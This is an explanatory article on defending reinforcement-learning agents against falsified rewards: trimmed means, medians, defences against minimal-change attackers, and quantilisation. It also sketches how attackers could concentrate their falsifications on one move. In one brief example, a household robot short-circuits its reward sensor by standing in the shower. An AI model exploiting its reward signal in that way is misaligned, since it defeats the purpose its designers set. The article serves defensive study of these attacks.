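A single false reward can greatly distort an average. Suppose the agent has recorded ten rewards for one move: 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1, 1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and a false −1,000. The nine true rewards average 1, but all ten average −99.1. If the agent drops the lowest and highest values, the other eight average 0.975. Changing the false reward to −1,000,000 would lower the ordinary average to about −100,000 but leave this *trimmed mean* at 0.975.

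Maity and Mitra built a version of Q-learning around this idea. They assume a simulator that, in each round, gives the agent one reward and one next cell for every move in every cell. The attacker sees everything and may falsify all the rewards in a share f of the rounds. The agent doesn't know which rounds these are, but it does know an upper limit for f. In each round, it does the following for every move:

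1. It adds the new reward to a list of all the rewards it has received for that move.
2. It splits the list into two halves and uses one half to set a low and a high cut-off. If f is 1%, at least the lowest 8% and the highest 8% of this half lie beyond the cut-offs.
3. It replaces any reward in the other half that lies beyond a cut-off with the cut-off itself, and then takes the average.
4. If this average is still implausibly large, the agent reduces it to a fixed limit, which becomes stricter as the list grows. The trimmed mean has a small chance of failing, and without this step a single failure could write a huge number into the table.
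5. It makes the ordinary Q-learning update, with the result in place of the latest reward.

After T rounds, the largest error in the table is, with high probability, at most about

c · r / ((1 − γ)^2.5 · √T) + c · r · √f / (1 − γ)

Here r is the largest possible size of a true reward and c is a constant. The part that contains T shrinks as training continues, at the same rate as for ordinary Q-learning without an attack. The part that contains f remains, but it doesn't depend on how large the false rewards are. The formula leaves out logarithms and a term for the starting table, which shrinks faster than the part that contains T. The guarantee requires f to be below 1/16.

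This is much better than an unlimited error, but the agent may still take the wrong route. With γ = 0.9, r = 1 and 1% false rewards, the remaining part of the bound is 0.1/0.1 = 1 times the constant, while the value gap in cell 1 of the corridor is 0.081. The error must stay below half this gap to guarantee the right order of values there, so even if the constant were 1, f would have to be below about one in 60,000. Actual errors may be much smaller than the bound, but the 2024 paper contains no experiments that would show this.

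The method also needs a lot of data. For 10,000 rounds in the corridor, with f at 1% and 90% confidence, the formula's high cut-off exceeds its low one only after about 880 rewards per move.

### Why some error is unavoidable

In 2024, Maity and Mitra conjectured that no method could remove the part of the error that contains √f. Their follow-up, *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, proves this by constructing two tasks with different correct values in which the agent observes the same pattern of rewards.

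Suppose the agent in the corridor receives a reward of 10 on 1% of its bumps into the wall and 0 on the rest. If the 10s are real, bumping forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, which is more than the 0.81 for walking to the goal, but if the attacker inserted them all, it is worth nothing. The records look the same in both cases, so the agent cannot tell which move is right, however much data it collects.

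This error is unavoidable only because genuine rewards may vary. If a move always earns the same true reward and fewer than half of its recorded rewards are false, the *median* (the middle value of the sorted list) is exactly right. In the grids of Majadas and colleagues, for example, flipping 45% of the goal rewards was enough to defeat every learned policy, but the median reward for reaching a goal would still have been correct.

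The median can be a bad choice when rewards vary even without an attack. On slippery Frozen Lake, moving right from the cell beside the goal succeeds on one try in three, so the median reward for that move is 0, and an agent using the median would never learn that the goal is worth anything. The agent could avoid this by grouping rewards by the cell it lands in, or by using a trimmed mean, which would stay close to 1/3.

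### Learning from a single run

A robot that learns by moving around sees one move at a time, and its successive positions are closely related. The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to this situation. The agent uses only one observation out of every τ, where τ is roughly how long its position takes to become independent of where it was before. This multiplies the shrinking part of the error by √τ. Another variant does not require a known bound on the size of true rewards, because its limit on plausible averages grows over time and eventually exceeds the right limit.

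Rarely tried moves are a problem because the agent has few samples for estimating their average reward. Suppose the corridor data come from a policy that heads for the goal with an exploration rate of 0.1. The least common move, going left from cell 3, then makes up about 1.6% of all moves. The 2025 guarantee divides the remaining error by this share, making the error about 62 times as large. The agent must also wait until it has tried every move often enough. In a run of 100,000 moves at 90% confidence, the basic version would treat every reward as 0 for about the first 66,000 moves.

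The robust versions came close to the correct values on Frozen Lake, the cliff walk and Taxi, as they had in the grid world described earlier. Ordinary Q-learning again had large errors.

In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, Maity and Mitra (2026) made the remaining error independent of rare moves. Their agent collects a long batch of experience, estimates every reward from it, and then updates the whole table once. When only the rewards are false, the remaining error matches the unavoidable error up to a constant.

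The batch method also handles false reports of the next cell. These are less dangerous than false rewards, which can be any number, because the attacker has to report a cell that is on the map. If the attacker reports cell 3 after 1% of the bumps in cell 1, the value of bumping rises by only 0.9 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.0017.

In a simulated grid with 100 states, the attacker replaced between 0.1% and 1% of the rewards with −1,000,000 and the same share of next cells with random ones. Ordinary Q-learning failed, while the batch method settled near the correct values, even when 20% of the observations were false, which is more than its proof allows. However, the discount factor was only 0.5, so errors accumulated less than they would at 0.9 or 0.99. The researchers measured errors in the value table, not whether the agent reached a goal.

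Both the 2025 and the 2026 guarantees assume that the attacker can falsify only a random subset of the rewards. An attacker who could choose which rewards to falsify would concentrate on one move. In the corridor data, bumps into the wall make up 1.7% of all moves, so an attacker who can falsify 2% of the rewards can falsify the reward for every bump. If all of those rewards are changed to 0.082, their trimmed mean and median are also 0.082, so neither recovers the true reward.

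### When the attacker changes no more than necessary

If every reward for a move may be false, the agent needs some other clue. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, get one by assuming that the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible, measured by the sum of squares, to put the target policy ahead of all others by a chosen margin. Because the attacker changes no more than this requires, the best alternatives to the target policy often trail it by exactly that margin.

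Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between route A, which earns 1, and route B, which earns 0. An attacker wants the robot to choose B, and wants B's reward to appear higher than A's by 0.1. The smallest change that does this lowers A's reward by 0.55 and raises B's by 0.55, so the robot receives 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B.

A robot without a defence always takes B and actually earns 0. A robot that knows the attacker's margin is 0.1 notices that B leads by exactly that much, and concludes that the true rewards are 0.45 + x for A and 0.55 − x for B, where x is unknown but not negative. Always taking B could earn far less than 0.55 if x is large, while always taking A earns at least 0.45. If the robot picks each route half the time, x cancels out and it earns 0.5 on average, whatever x is.

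For larger tasks, there is one such unknown for every move that falls short of the target policy by exactly the margin. The defence considers only policies that none of these unknowns can make worse, and picks the one with the highest return under the false rewards. Standard software can solve this problem efficiently. The agent has to know where its moves lead, and the theory requires that every policy eventually visits every state.

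Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defended agent's return under the true rewards is at least as high as its return under the false ones. In the example, both returns are 0.5. They also limit the agent's loss relative to that of an undefended agent, but only if a further condition holds. If it doesn't, some true rewards would leave the defended agent worse off than if it had done what the attacker wanted.

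On the four-state chain that Rakhsha and colleagues had attacked, the undefended agent earned an average reward per step of −0.42 under the true rewards, and the defended agent earned 0.03. The best possible score was 0.34, so the defence recovered a little over half of the loss. On the nine-state navigation task, the undefended agent scored −0.26, compared with a best possible score of 0.45. The defended agent did much better as long as it did not underestimate the attacker's margin.

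A real defender would have to guess this margin, and both kinds of wrong guess have a price. Suppose the robot assumes that the margin is at most 0.2:

- **The attacker uses a margin of 0.3.** The robot sees 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B. The lead is too large to look like an attack, so the robot always takes B and earns 0. This costs the attacker little, since each reward changes by 0.65 instead of 0.55.
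- **There is no attack, and the true rewards are 0.45 and 0.55.** The lead looks suspicious, so the robot takes each route half the time and earns 0.5 instead of 0.55.

Small random errors in the rewards can also hide the exact margins that the defence relies on. In tests with noise added after the attack, the defended agent still did better than the undefended one, but its advantage shrank. Treating margins as suspicious even when they were only roughly equal helped, but could lower the score when there was no noise. An attacker could presumably add such noise on purpose.

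An attacker may also change tactics after seeing how the agent defends itself. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) treats this as a game over many rounds. During the game, the defender tries different settings, such as the largest margin it will suspect, and favours those that have worked well, using an established algorithm called Exp3.

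The defender's total shortfall compared with the best single setting grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. This guarantee is of little use if even the best setting works badly.

### When every reward in a place is false

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study false rewards that may come from a faulty sensor, a bug or a hijacked signal, and make no assumption about an attacker's motives. A place that gives a false reward gives the same one each time the agent visits. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward.

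No learner can cope with partly false rewards without further assumptions. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in room A and 0 in room B. Both may be true, or both may be false, with true rewards of 0 in A and 1 in B. If the robot spends 70% of its time in A, it earns 0.7 per step in the first case and 0.3 in the second. However it divides its time, the two results add up to 1, so it cannot be sure of more than 0.5. The general proof compares the same kind of paired cases, with each true reward r in one replaced by 1 − r in the other, and shows that every learner's worst-case loss is at least half of the largest loss possible.

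Limiting the number of places with false rewards doesn't ensure that an agent learns correctly. Everitt and colleagues describe tasks in which the observed reward is false in at most two places, at least half of the risky places have true rewards of 0.5 or more, and the agent can move around freely. An agent that knows all this and weighs the possibilities correctly can still settle in one of the worst places. It learns about a place's reward only while it is there, so it gets no evidence from elsewhere that the observed reward is too high.

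One remedy is to let the agent learn about a place's reward from other places. For example, a person might carefully evaluate some situations from time to time, or the agent might watch an expert and infer which places are worth reaching. If at most q places give false information, the agent can learn the true reward of any place it can observe from a place known to give true information or from more than 2q places. With q = 2, observations from five places are enough, because at least three of them are correct and agree.

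Such a vote works only if the sources fail independently. Three copies of a value table don't meet this condition if they all receive the same false reward. For the vehicle that measures its progress by GPS, a false signal might also deceive a second GPS receiver, but it would not deceive a roadside camera.

Everitt and colleagues' other remedy is to optimise less. In *quantilisation*, the agent picks at random among the options that look good instead of always taking the one that looks best. Suppose 100 places have true rewards of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, and a fault makes the agent observe a reward of 1 at the worst place. An agent that maximises its observed reward goes there and gets a true reward of 0. An agent that picks at random among the 51 places with observed rewards of at least 0.5 gets a true reward of 0.73 on average.

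Everitt and colleagues find that an agent can learn correctly from partly false rewards when good places greatly outnumber faulty ones, and they illustrate their results with simple experiments. Many navigation tasks don't meet this condition. Frozen Lake has only one rewarding cell, so a false reward elsewhere would leave the agent choosing between two places, only one of which is good.

### What each defence takes for granted

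None of these defences needs a limit on the size of a false reward. They differ in where they allow false rewards and in what they cost when every reward is true:

| Defence | Which rewards may be false | What else has to hold | Cost without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Fewer than half for each move | Each move has a constant true reward | More memory, and wrong values if true rewards vary |
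| Trimmed mean | A small share for each move | The agent knows an upper limit for this share | More memory, slower learning, and rare rewards may disappear |
| Defence against smallest changes | All of them | The attacker changes no more than necessary, and the agent doesn't underestimate the margin | The agent may avoid the best policy without need |
| Independent sources | All those from a few places | Enough other sources are correct | Extra sensors or human evaluations |
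| Quantilisation | All those from a few places | Good places greatly outnumber faulty ones | The agent gives up the best option |

Protecting an agent against false rewards can make it perform considerably worse. In the example with 100 places, an agent using quantilisation would earn about 0.75 if no sensor were faulty, compared with 0.99 for an agent that always picks the best place. A trimmed mean that allows for 1% false rewards ignores at least the highest 8% of rewards, so an agent using it would learn that a move earns nothing if that move reaches the goal on only one try in twenty.

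The statistical methods protect least against fixed attacks, which earlier sections described in most detail. A fixed attack changes the reward for a move by the same modest amount every time, so there are no extreme values to trim and no majority of true rewards to find. Large gaps between action values can limit the effect of such small changes, and certificates for recorded data can help if the attacker has altered only a few episodes.
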